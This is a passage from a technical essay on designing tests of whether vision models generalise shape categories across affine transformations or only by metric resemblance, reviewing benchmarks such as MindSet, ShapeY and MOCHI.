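A composite like this is attractive for matching foils because no one can accuse the experimenter of picking the one measure that gives the desired result. But the choice of descriptors still matters. When Morgenstern and colleagues rebuilt the space from random halves of the descriptors, the distances between 200 test shapes correlated at 0.69 to 0.93. Changing the sample of animals hardly mattered. The scaling also comes from animals, and there is no particular reason to expect it to suit plain polygons.

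Some of the descriptors aren't metric in Green's sense, either. Solidity, one of the 109, is the share of a figure's convex hull that the figure fills. The hull is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around the figure. Affine maps preserve ratios of areas and carry hulls to hulls, so they leave solidity unchanged. An experimenter who matched foils on such a descriptor would be including part of the abstract shape in the measure of metric resemblance.

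A workable compromise is to choose a few measures before seeing any results, leave out those that no affine map can alter, and require each foil to be at least as close to the original shape as its paired affine variant on all the rest. The experimenter can then run the same test on dummy models that each compute just one of the remaining measures. Every dummy should score the foil as at least as close as the affine variant, and if one doesn't, the stimuli contain a mistake.

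### Slanted squares and tilted squares

A flat tile tilted away from a distant camera looks compressed in one direction. As Green notes, any affine transformation is equivalent to at most two such parallel projections in a row, and often to just one. The square sheared by 0.6 is a case in point. Apart from its size, it is exactly what a distant camera would record of a square tile tilted by about 56 degrees around a suitable axis. (The cosine of the tilt has to equal 1/s, or 0.55.)

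A model that accepts the parallelogram might have an affine category, or it might be treating the figure as a square tile tilted in depth. The second would be an achievement, but it wouldn't be abstraction, because tilting a tile doesn't change its metric shape. A flat figure on a blank background can't distinguish between these explanations.

Solid objects help because shearing them can produce images that tilting them cannot. If an experimenter shears a block across the camera's line of sight, and its visible corners don't all lie in one plane, no distant view of the original block produces the same image. A model therefore can't pass the test just by tolerating changes in viewpoint. But Todd and Petrov show a normal head and one sheared along the line of sight that are indistinguishable from the front, although the distortion is obvious from the side. Neither shading nor motion over only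 two frames is enough to tell such shapes apart. An experimenter should therefore shear objects across the line of sight or show each one from several sides.

A model may also have been trained on sheared images, since common augmentation recipes include them. Keeping the test figures out of the augmented images doesn't fully solve this, because tolerance learned on some objects can carry over to others. *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* (2021) describes networks that were trained to tolerate transformations of objects from ShapeNet, a collection of three-dimensional models, and then tested on ETH-80, a set of objects with a different appearance. Average accuracy was only about 6.5 percentage points lower than for new ShapeNet objects. The networks chose among five options, and even in the worst case, a change of viewpoint,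 accuracy stayed far above the 20% expected from guessing. If the same holds for shears, a network that has seen thousands of sheared dogs could accept a sheared square because it learned from the dogs to tolerate shears.

The *MindSet* (2024) collection offers a way to control for this. It includes one dataset of flat transformations (rotation, shift, scaling and shear) and another of rotations in depth. One suggested procedure is to train a network on each object in a single standard pose, test it on the transformed images, and repeat this after different kinds of earlier training. For the family test, this would mean comparing copies of one network whose earlier training was done with and without stretched or sheared images of any kind. If a ready-made model's training recipe is unknown, the best available check is to push s far beyond the usual augmentation range and look for a sudden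 drop.

### Abstraction in the readout

Even a clear success leaves some doubt about where the abstraction comes from, because the readout can contribute a lot of it. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) gives an example involving parallelism, in which readouts had to separate random stripes of constant width from the background. Readouts trained on natural images had accuracies between 0.59 and 0.65 across six vision transformers, compared with 0.63 for a baseline based on area. Training the readouts on the striped images instead raised the accuracies to between 0.86 and 0.92, and DINOv3-L went from the lowest of the six to within 0.002 of the highest.

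The transformers evidently carried information about parallel edges that the first set of readouts didn't use. The first set is more relevant to how a learned category extends, because nobody had trained it on the property being tested.

The readout should learn only from the base figures. It also helps to train the same readout on raw pixels and on the features of an untrained network. If either version passes the test, the success comes from the readout or the stimuli rather than from what the vision model learned.

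The results also depend on how much of the network is retrained. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* reports retraining networks on objects seen only from a standard viewpoint. When only the final layer was retrained, the vision transformer recognised 95% of images with three-dimensional cues and 84% of flat ones, a gap in the same direction as people's (92% and 87%). When all the weights were retrained, networks could recognise objects from unusual viewpoints by outline alone, which people found harder. Retraining a whole network on squares may likewise create a tolerance that the original model lacked, or destroy one that it had. Experimenters should therefore report results for both kinds of retraining, as Baker and colleagues did for circles and squares.

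Some studies do without a trained readout. Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues, in *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning to Classify Objects*, analysed networks' internal representations directly. *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks* (2024) used the test with six quadrilaterals and took the network's choice to be the picture farthest from the average of all six. These methods add nothing to the model, but, like other tests based on raw distances, they may miss a property that a readout could use. If the two approaches disagree, the property is present in the network's activity but doesn't dominate it.

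A further complication, whatever the readout, is that a metric representation could also pass the family test. Green describes Ullman's theory that vision stores only the coordinates of features such as corners, and recognises an object when a new set of coordinates is a linear combination of stored ones. Green counts this as a metric representation because it makes only coordinates explicit. If X lists the square's four horizontal coordinates and Y its vertical ones, the sheared square's lists are X + 0.6Y and Y, which are combinations of the originals. The same is true of every affine variant of a flat figure, once a constant is allowed for shifts, but not of any tapered figure. A system that stored only coordinates and compared them by this rule would therefore pass the test perfectly.

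The test therefore measures how a model extends a category and can't, on its own, show the form in which the model stores shapes. That limit matters little here, since the disagreement is about generalisation. But a model's success wouldn't support the layered view that Green defends for human vision, because that view concerns what the system represents explicitly.

### Families that share a skeleton

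Affine equivalence is also just one way for two figures to have something abstract in common. Green argues in *A Pluralist Perspective on Shape Constancy* that people perceive several kinds of sameness when an object's own structure changes, and that two of these kinds concern the object's skeleton. A shape skeleton runs along the middle of an object's parts, like a stick figure. For a flat figure, it consists of the centres of all the circles that fit inside the outline and touch it in at least two places.

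A square's skeleton is its two diagonals. Stretching the square into a rectangle turns the crossing point into a line with a fork at each end, so an affine map can change a skeleton's layout. Conversely, replacing an object's straight tubes with bulging ones keeps the skeleton but removes the straight edges, which an affine map would preserve. Neither affine equivalence nor a shared skeleton guarantees the other, so a model could fail completely on affine families and still generalise a category across objects that share a skeleton.

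Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2022), in *Perception of an object's global shape is best described by a model*, built families of the second kind. They showed infants of 6 to 12 months a rotating video of one unfamiliar object until the infants lost interest. They then alternated two objects with new surfaces, one with the same skeleton as the original and one with a different skeleton. Of 34 infants, 25 looked longer at the object with the different skeleton, which suggests that they had grouped the other one with the original. On the first test trial, the infants' interest revived even for the object with the familiar skeleton, so they could tell the surfaces apart.

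In the first experiment, the two test objects also differed in the rough arrangement of their parts, such as two parts below a third instead of one on either side, so the infants might have been responding only to that. A second experiment kept the rough arrangement constant and ruled this out, because 33 of 48 infants still looked longer at the new skeleton.

Ayzenberg and Lourenco ran the same videos through several models, including a ResNet trained on ordinary photographs, one trained on repainted photographs and one trained on first-person video recorded from infants. Because ordinary classifiers usually need examples of more than one category, the researchers fed each model's output into an autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce its input. They trained the autoencoder on the first object only, then measured its error in reproducing the test objects, treating a large error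 as equivalent to a long look from an infant. In the first experiment, every model beat chance, but infants and a model that computed skeletons did significantly better than all four neural networks trained for recognition or on infant video.

This design suits the question unusually well because the learner gets one member of a family and has to extend it. The autoencoder is also a neat solution to the readout problem. But the objects with different skeletons weren't strict foils. A model that compared only pixels also beat chance in the first experiment, so the object with the same skeleton must have been somewhat closer in pixels too. With matched foils, the pixel model would have scored at or below chance.

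An experimenter would need several sets of families to test whether a model generalises by any abstract property, not just affine shape. One set might preserve affine shape, another the skeleton, and another only the number of holes, each with foils that break that property but no broader one. If the model failed only the affine set, that would be evidence against affine categories but not proof that it relies on metric resemblance.

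### Why shape bias can't stand in for the test

Shape bias is a widely used measure of how much a model relies on shape. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test, which has 1,200 images that each combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's shape with a bear's fur. The model assigns each image to one of 16 categories. Researchers discard every image for which it names neither the shape's category nor the texture's, and shape bias is the share of the remaining decisions that match the shape.

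This procedure doesn't alter the cat's shape in a controlled way, so a model that compares outlines point by point would answer "cat", and so would a model that represents abstractly how a cat's parts fit together. In the three-shape test, the square, the slanted shape and the tapered shape can all have the same plain surface. No decision can then be based on texture, so shape bias can't be calculated.

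The measure also doesn't account for accuracy. Suppose a model follows the shape on 90 images and the texture on 10, and names something irrelevant on the other 1,100. Its shape bias is 0.90, not far below the 0.96 that people score.

Wolff and colleagues raised shape bias without further training by blurring the test images. The more they blurred the images, the higher the shape bias of a large CLIP transformer rose from its starting value of 0.60. Blur removes fine texture and leaves little except the coarse outline. They argue that this effect largely explains the shape bias of 0.99 that earlier researchers had reported for the image generator Imagen, which shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels.

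Shape bias doesn't have a stable relation to how well models recognise objects. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) compared 16 families of network designs. Shape bias and ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.78 among the ResNeXt networks, but the correlation among the vision transformers was 0.22 and not statistically significant.

The blur result also shows how the two measures could move in opposite directions. Blurring an image removes texture, but it also softens corners and edges, which makes a slight taper harder to detect. A model that could barely distinguish the taper from the square in a sharp image might accept both in a blurred one, even though its shape bias had increased.

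## What the closest existing tests have found

No published benchmark appears to teach a model one member of an affine-equivalent family and then test it on the other members against metrically matched foils. Researchers have built parts of such a test for other purposes. Some studies apply affine maps to images but include no foils. Others compare two controlled kinds of change, but either the changes aren't affine or the models never have to extend a category to the altered figures.

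### Affine changes to handwritten digits

The closest work is about repairing distorted images. *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* (2026) tests a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, on digits distorted by unknown affine transformations or homographies (projective transformations of the plane). The network is highly accurate on undistorted digits but much less accurate under either kind of transformation.

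The drop in accuracy looks like evidence against an affine category, because a sheared 4 is affine-equivalent to the original. But affine categories may themselves cause part of the drop. The affine group contains every rotation, and a 6 turned upside down is more or less a 9, so a network that sorted digits purely by affine shape would confuse the two and lose accuracy.

Rotation also causes a more general problem. It preserves metric shape, yet a CNN trained on upright digits may well fail on rotated ones, so an average over the whole affine group can't show whether rotation or distortion caused the errors. A researcher could separate the two, because any matrix A is equivalent to a rotation or reflection, then a stretch along two perpendicular axes, then another rotation or reflection. The ratio of the two stretches is s, the scale of distortion proposed for the family test. Varying the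 rotation while holding s at 1 measures the accuracy lost to rotation, and any further loss as s rises comes from changing the metric shape. If accuracy were 60% at s = 1 and 55% at s = 1.8, for example, distortion would account for very little of the drop.

Comparing the homographies with affine maps isn't a fair test of whether a model generalises by abstract shape or by metric resemblance. Homographies can make parallel lines converge, which affine maps can't, but they include all the affine maps, and a typical homography turns, stretches and shears a digit as well as tapering it. Digits also have few parallel strokes that a homography could make converge. A fair comparison would need pairs of transformations, one affine and one not, that move the strokes equally far.

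The paper is mainly about recovering the lost accuracy. Its method, TIED, looks for a transformation that, when undone, gives the image a low "energy", meaning that the image looks typical to a trained model. Two rival methods that search step by step, ITS and FoCal, got decent results on the affine digits when the energy came from the classifier itself. With a suitable choice of energy, TIED did better than affConv and homConv. These are equivariant networks, designed to guarantee that when an image undergoes an affine or projective transformation, their internal activity changes predictably to match.

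Such a system may tolerate shears well, but the tolerance comes from the search, not from anything the classifier learned about shape. It could also pass a test on sheared figures while failing to reject the foils. An affine search can turn a sheared square back into an exact square. With the tapered square, whose top edge is cut to 0.9, at best it leaves each corner about 0.025 out of place, and a classifier with any tolerance would accept that. A search over homographies would turn both figures into perfect squares. So high accuracy on affine-transformed digits, however a system achieves it, isn't evidence that the system distinguishes parallelograms from other four-sided figures.

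### Moved parts and changed relations

Unlike the digit tests, Malhotra and colleagues' work on object parts compares two kinds of change to the same figure. The comparison goes back to a 1996 experiment in which Hummel and Stankiewicz trained people to identify a small set of artificial figures made of parts. *MindSet*, which recreates the stimuli of 30 psychological experiments for use with vision models, describes the altered figures they used. A coordinate change moves a part but keeps the relations between the parts. A relational change alters one of those relations categorically, for example by moving a part from above another to beside it. People were much more likely to mistake the altered figure for the original after a coordinate change than after a relational one.

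Malhotra and colleagues asked where this sensitivity comes from. One hypothesis is that learning to classify objects is enough to produce it, because relations are highly diagnostic of what an object is. This is essentially the argument for acquired abstract shape, applied to people. If it were right, CNNs trained to classify large sets of objects should show the sensitivity too.

The networks' internal activity showed no human-like sensitivity to relational changes. In tests with precisely controlled deformations, the number of changed relations best predicted people's responses, while the networks were equally sensitive to every kind of change.

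The last experiment bears on whether training decides which kind of shape a model acquires. Malhotra and colleagues changed the statistics of the training images so that relations were the only thing that indicated the category. The networks still did not become more sensitive to relations in general. (The qualification matters, because a network could learn the particular relation it needs without learning to use relations.)

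This result is a problem for the view that the right training can produce either kind of generalisation. Defenders of that view can reply that the result covers only supervised CNNs, whereas the models that did best on the visual anagrams had learned from captions or without labels. Malhotra and colleagues think the obstacle is more fundamental than the choice of training images. On their account, people use the retinal image to build a representation of the object in the world, and they interpret a change of relations as a change to that object. Classifying images doesn't require a network to do this.

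In an earlier preprint from the group, *The contrasting shape representations that support object recognition in humans and CNNs*, Malhotra, Dujmovic and colleagues challenge the claim that CNNs in the correct learning environment can learn to classify objects by shape, as people do. They accept that a shape bias is desirable in a model of human vision. But a network can have this bias and still represent shape quite differently from a person, so the two groups of findings are compatible.

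This tells us less about the slanted parallelogram than one might hope, because Malhotra and colleagues sort deformations by how many relations they change, not by whether an affine map could produce them. The relation "above" isn't an abstract shape property in Green's terms, because it doesn't survive turning a figure upside down, which is a similarity transformation. Whether two parts touch, by contrast, is a topological property. A shear of the whole figure keeps parallel edges parallel but can make a right angle oblique, so a scheme that listed "perpendicular" among the relations would count it as a relational change.

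The figures with a moved part have a further limitation. An affine map of the plane is fixed by what it does to three points that don't lie on one line. If the experimenter moves one part and the stationary parts contain three such points, the only affine map that keeps those points in place is the one that moves nothing. The altered figure is therefore outside the original's affine family, whether the move changed a relation or only a coordinate. A network with a perfect affine category should reject both altered figures, with no basis for ranking one as worse than the other. Equal sensitivity to the two changes is thus compatible with affine shape as well as with metric resemblance.

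Knowing how strong the equal responses were would help distinguish two explanations. A network that relies on local features and ignores their arrangement should hardly respond when an intact part moves, whatever the direction. A network that compares whole figures metrically should respond more the farther the part moves. Each network would be equally sensitive to coordinate and relational changes of the same size, but the level of sensitivity would differ greatly between the two.

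### Fifteen models on two of the contrasts

*MindSet* extends the comparison to newer designs. In the March 2026 version, Biscione, Montero, Dujmović and their co-authors ran nine of the 30 experiments on 15 networks: two ResNets, two ResNeXts, three ConvNeXts, two FocalNets, and six vision transformers of the ViT and DeiT families. The networks varied in size and training data, and some were trained on captioned images. The nine experiments included the relational contrast and the contrast between non-accidental and metric changes.

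For both, the team used a detection test that measured how similar a network's activity was for the original figure and an altered one. In a human-like network, a coordinate change should alter the activity less than a relational change, and a metric change should alter it less than a non-accidental one.

The networks showed the human pattern for non-accidental properties but not for relations. So the insensitivity to relations that Malhotra and colleagues found in CNNs isn't limited to older or purely convolutional networks.

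The published comparison uses only one layer per network, the one with the largest difference between the two conditions. The team chose this because studies that match networks to brain activity usually report the best layer too. But if "largest" means largest in the human direction, at least one of the many layers will probably favour that direction even in a network with no real preference. This makes the success on non-accidental properties weaker evidence and the failure on relations stronger evidence, because the networks failed even at their most favourable layer. The team reports that results often varied considerably across layers and that some apparent similarities to people did not hold up under closer analysis.

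The networks did poorly even though all but the two FocalNets, which nobody had scored, rank high on Brain-Score, a benchmark of how well a network predicts brain activity and behaviour. Two of the ConvNeXts held the top two places. The team argues that networks can too easily do well on such benchmarks for the wrong reasons, because ordinary images contain many cues that occur together. They cite work by Malhotra and Bowers in which the scores for two visual areas depended largely on the backgrounds of the scenes rather than the objects.

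The split between the two contrasts makes sense if networks rely on local features. A short stretch of contour shows whether an edge is straight or curved, so a network can register this without relating one part of a figure to another. To register whether one part sits above or beside another, it needs information about both parts. Parallelism is an intermediate case, because it is a relation between two edges but a network can detect it from their orientations alone. Neither result settles how these 15 networks would treat a figure that lost its parallel sides.

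### Straight, slightly curved, very curved

The design of the non-accidental sets weakens them as evidence of abstraction. Like Kubilius and colleagues' triplets, each set takes an intermediate value of one feature, such as a slight curve, as the reference and compares it with a more curved variant and a straight one. One group of images uses pairs of lines and the other uses geons. The geons come in shaded, outline and silhouette versions, because a network comparing shaded pictures might be responding to the shading.

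Straightness is therefore at the end of the curvature scale. The two variants lie on opposite sides of the reference, and a network could separate them from it unequally just because its own scale is uneven. Suppose its activity represents curvature c as log(c + 0.1), which compresses large values. The reference has c = 1, the more curved variant has c = 2 and the straight one has c = 0, so both variants differ from the reference by one unit of curvature. But the network's activity changes by log(2.1/1.1), about 0.65, for the more curved variant and by log(1.1/0.1), about 2.40, for the straight one. This network would easily pass the test even though it only measures curvature on a compressed scale.

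This kind of compression is common in perception. Weber's law states that the smallest change a person can detect is a constant fraction of the starting value, so it's as easy to tell a 1 cm line from a 2 cm line as a 2 cm line from a 4 cm line. One of MindSet's 30 datasets tests for it. Jacob and colleagues had already reported a similar effect for line length in the later convolutional layers of VGG-16, but they didn't check whether the fraction stayed constant, and the effect wasn't reliable for brightness.

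The test with the sheared and tapered squares avoids this problem. Both changes start from the square, and the shear is larger than the taper in displacement, angle, edge length and overlap. A network that compresses any of these measurements will shrink the larger change more than the smaller one, but it can't reverse their order. If the network treats the sheared square as closer to the original, it must be using something other than these measurements.

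### Adding the same dot to both pictures

MindSet also describes a way to control the metric difference exactly, which Pomerantz and his colleagues devised for experiments on people. People saw a set of pictures, each containing a single dot, and had to find the one whose dot was in a different place as fast as they could. The experimenters then added one or more dots in the same places in every picture. The added dots carried no information on their own and didn't change the number of pixels by which the pictures differed. Yet people found the odd picture faster, because the added dots formed a pattern with the original ones.

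In one version, the pictures differ in linearity, with the dots falling on a straight line in only one of them. Linearity is an abstract property, since all affine and projective maps preserve it. In another version, the pictures differ in proximity, which is metric. Proximity helps people most, followed by linearity and then by the orientation of a pair of dots. Here a metric property had a larger effect than a projective one, so Todd and colleagues' finding that changes higher on Klein's ladder are always easier to detect doesn't hold for every kind of figure.

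Biscione and Bowers tested deep networks on stimuli of this kind and found them sensitive to some of the emergent patterns, but only in their later layers. In people, such patterns seem to take effect early, fast enough for the odd picture to pop out. This difference isn't evidence against networks generalising by abstract shape. A classifier's label depends on its last layers, so a property that emerges late could still affect how it extends a category.

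The method would also work for parallel sides. One picture would show a vertical line and the other a line tilted by 10 degrees. Adding a second vertical line to both pictures creates a parallel pair in one of them, while adding a line tilted by 30 degrees to both creates none. Either addition leaves the pixel difference between the two pictures unchanged. If a network separates the pictures better with the added vertical line than with the added tilted line, it must be responding to how the lines relate. The uneven-scale objection applies here too, because the angle between the lines goes from 0 to 10 degrees in one case and from 30 to 20 in the other. An experimenter would therefore need to test several angles to see whether the response jumps at zero or rises smoothly towards it.

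### Tests that leave metric shape alone

Several other benchmarks have names or descriptions that suggest they test abstract shape, but in all of them the correct answer is also correct when judged by metric resemblance alone.

The configural shape index, introduced in 2024, is the easiest of these tests to misread. It is a model's tolerance for "affine" transformations minus its tolerance for scrambling an object's features into a new configuration. A good representation of shape is supposed to ignore the first and react to the second. But the affine transformations used are shifts, rotations and changes of scale, which are all similarity transformations. A model that lined up two outlines and compared them point by point would therefore get a high index, and so would a model with an affine category.

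With different stimuli, the same subtraction could separate them by its sign alone. The first score could be tolerance for a square sheared by 0.6, and the second could be tolerance for the tapered square with its top edge cut to 0.9. The two hypothetical models from the discussion of Shepard's law both generalise by exp(−5d). The model that adds up corner displacement generalises to the sheared square with strength 0.002 and to the tapered one with strength 0.61, for an index of about −0.60. The model that registers only departures from a parallelogram gives strengths of 1 and 0.61, for an index of about 0.39.

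*ShapeY* (Nam, Rios and Mel, 2026) presents a benchmark of 68,200 greyscale images of 200 three-dimensional objects, with 341 images per object. The images cover many viewpoints, with optional changes unrelated to shape. Scoring uses nearest-neighbour matching. For a given view, the program finds the image that produces the most similar activity in the model, and the match is correct if it shows the same object. An object's metric shape doesn't change when the camera moves around it, so a system that recovered every object's exact proportions could get a perfect score.

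The method is more useful here than the stimuli. The first version, *ShapeY* (2021), points out that matching errors can be used to estimate roughly how large a change in viewpoint affects the model as much as a given change in shape. If a modest rotation in depth, or a switch from a dark to a light background, shifts the model's activity as much as replacing the object with one from another category, the model is representing shape badly.

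Finding the taper that is as distant from the original square as a given shear would measure how much weight parallel sides get. In the weighted distance d = am + b|q|, a shear by k has m = 2k and |q| = 0, so its distance is 2ka. Shortening the top edge by t gives m = t and |q| = t, so its distance is (a + b)t. The two distances are equal when t = 2ka/(a + b). A shear of 0.6 is therefore equivalent to shortening the top edge by 0.3 if b is three times a, but by only 0.1 if b is 11 times a. An experimenter could find the matching t for any model, without giving it any labels, by tapering the square until the model's activity differs from its activity for the original square by as much as it does under the shear.

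One objection to relying so heavily on raw distances is that a readout can ignore the features that dominate them. A network whose activity mostly reflected lighting could match views poorly and still classify well if a few features reliably carried the shape. The 2021 paper argues that matching views is more fundamental than classifying, and that it would be paradoxical if a system classified objects correctly but couldn't rate the similarity of two views, but a selective readout could explain that result.

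Bonnen, Fu and colleagues (2024) built a similar benchmark, MOCHI (Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and in Image models), to compare models with people. Each trial shows three images taken from random viewpoints, two of them of the same object, and the task is to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The human data come from 35,000 trials with more than 500 participants, and include response times and eye movements as well as accuracy. The models include DINOv2, CLIP and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. MOCHI is a good way to compare people and models on three-dimensional shape, but as with ShapeY, the matching pair is one rigid object, so accepting a stretched copy as "the same" would count as an error.

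*Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested whether these models could match images of identical shapes that differed in orientation, texture, colour or surroundings. It used a very large collection of shapes and textures extracted automatically from natural images. The models scored significantly below people. They relied mainly on high-level, semantic features and did poorly on what the study calls abstract shapes.

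The word means something different there. An abstract shape in that study is one with no associated category, such as an irregular blob, whereas in Green's sense a perfectly familiar square has abstract properties. The finding still matters for the family test. A model that leans on names might accept a slanted square because the word "square" fits it better than any other label available, and might treat an unnamed four-sided figure quite differently. Including families built from shapes nobody has a word for would show whether a model's success depends on vocabulary. (The study dates from March 2025, and vision-language models have improved a lot since, so the size of the gap may well have changed.)

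### Unusual poses

Photographs of objects in odd positions test models in a setting closer to everyday use. *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (2026) describes state-of-the-art networks as brittle when objects appear in unusual poses, scales or positions, even though they match or outperform people on many standard benchmarks. It cites six studies, including Abbas and Deny (2023) and Ollikka and colleagues (2025), but these were published between 2019 and 2025, so none of them tested models released in 2026.

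Turning an object doesn't change its shape, so in one respect these tests are no closer to the question than ShapeY. But they bear indirectly on shears, because a distant view of a tilted flat tile is affine-equivalent to the frontal view. Since s = 1/cos(tilt), a 60-degree tilt gives an s of 2 and a 75-degree tilt gives about 3.9. These steep views belong to the frontal view's affine family, so a network that can't recognise flat objects at steep tilts doesn't have a category that covers the whole family. Failures on solid objects are harder to interpret, because turning a solid object hides some surfaces and reveals others.

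A network could recognise a tilted tile by working out its position in depth, which would rely on metric information rather than abstract shape. There is some evidence that older CNNs don't do this. In an experiment that *MindSet* recreates, Jacob and colleagues began with a pair of simple line figures and added identical lines to both. People tell the two figures apart much faster when the added lines make them look three-dimensional. VGG-16 showed no such advantage, which suggests that it wasn't representing the figures in depth. However, VGG-16 is only one network, from 2014, so the result is weak support for a general claim, and the multi-view networks of O'Connell and colleagues may well behave differently.

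The 2026 paper's proposed remedy is to learn a group of transformations from examples, which could produce something other than a wider margin. Equivariant networks guarantee robustness to such a group, but the designer has to choose it in advance. The researchers trained an encoder, which turns an image into a list of activity values, together with an operator that acts on those values as the transformation acts on the image. They used noisy MNIST digits with a limited range of rotations and shifts, and report that the approach can work for classifying images outside the training distribution.

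Such an operator might work beyond its training range because transformations combine. Rotating by 10 degrees nine times is the same as rotating by 90. Similarly, shearing by j and then by k along the same direction sends (x, y) to (x + (j + k)y, y), which is a single shear by j + k. An operator that had learned a shear of 0.1 could therefore, in principle, be applied six times to produce a shear of 0.6. A model that recognised the result would be using a rule about how figures change, not just their closeness to the training examples. But the demonstration covers rotation and translation, which are similarity transformations, unlike shears. Small errors in a learned operator would also grow with each repetition.

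### The tests that do change metric shape

The table is limited to tests that change an object's own proportions or arrangement, because only those can help separate metric from abstract generalisation.

| Test | What changes | Metrically matched foils | Does it measure generalisation? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted digits, in *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* | Whole image, by affine or projective maps | None | Yes, from ordinary digits to distorted ones | Large loss of accuracy under both |
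| Relations between parts, in Malhotra and colleagues | Relations or coordinates of an object's parts | Precisely controlled deformations, but sorted by relations and not by affine shape | Mostly no; it compares internal activity | CNNs equally sensitive to all changes; people mainly to relational ones |
| The same contrast in 15 networks, in *MindSet* | Relations or coordinates of an object's parts | Coordinate changes serve as the comparison, but both kinds of change can break affine shape | No, detection only | No human-like preference |
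| Non-accidental against metric changes, in *MindSet* | One feature, such as curvature | Changes in opposite directions from a reference, so an uneven scale could explain a difference | No, detection only | Human-like at each network's strongest layer |
| Added dots, in Biscione and Bowers's experiments | Position of one dot, with identical dots added to both pictures | Yes, exactly | No, detection only | Sensitivity to some patterns, in later layers |
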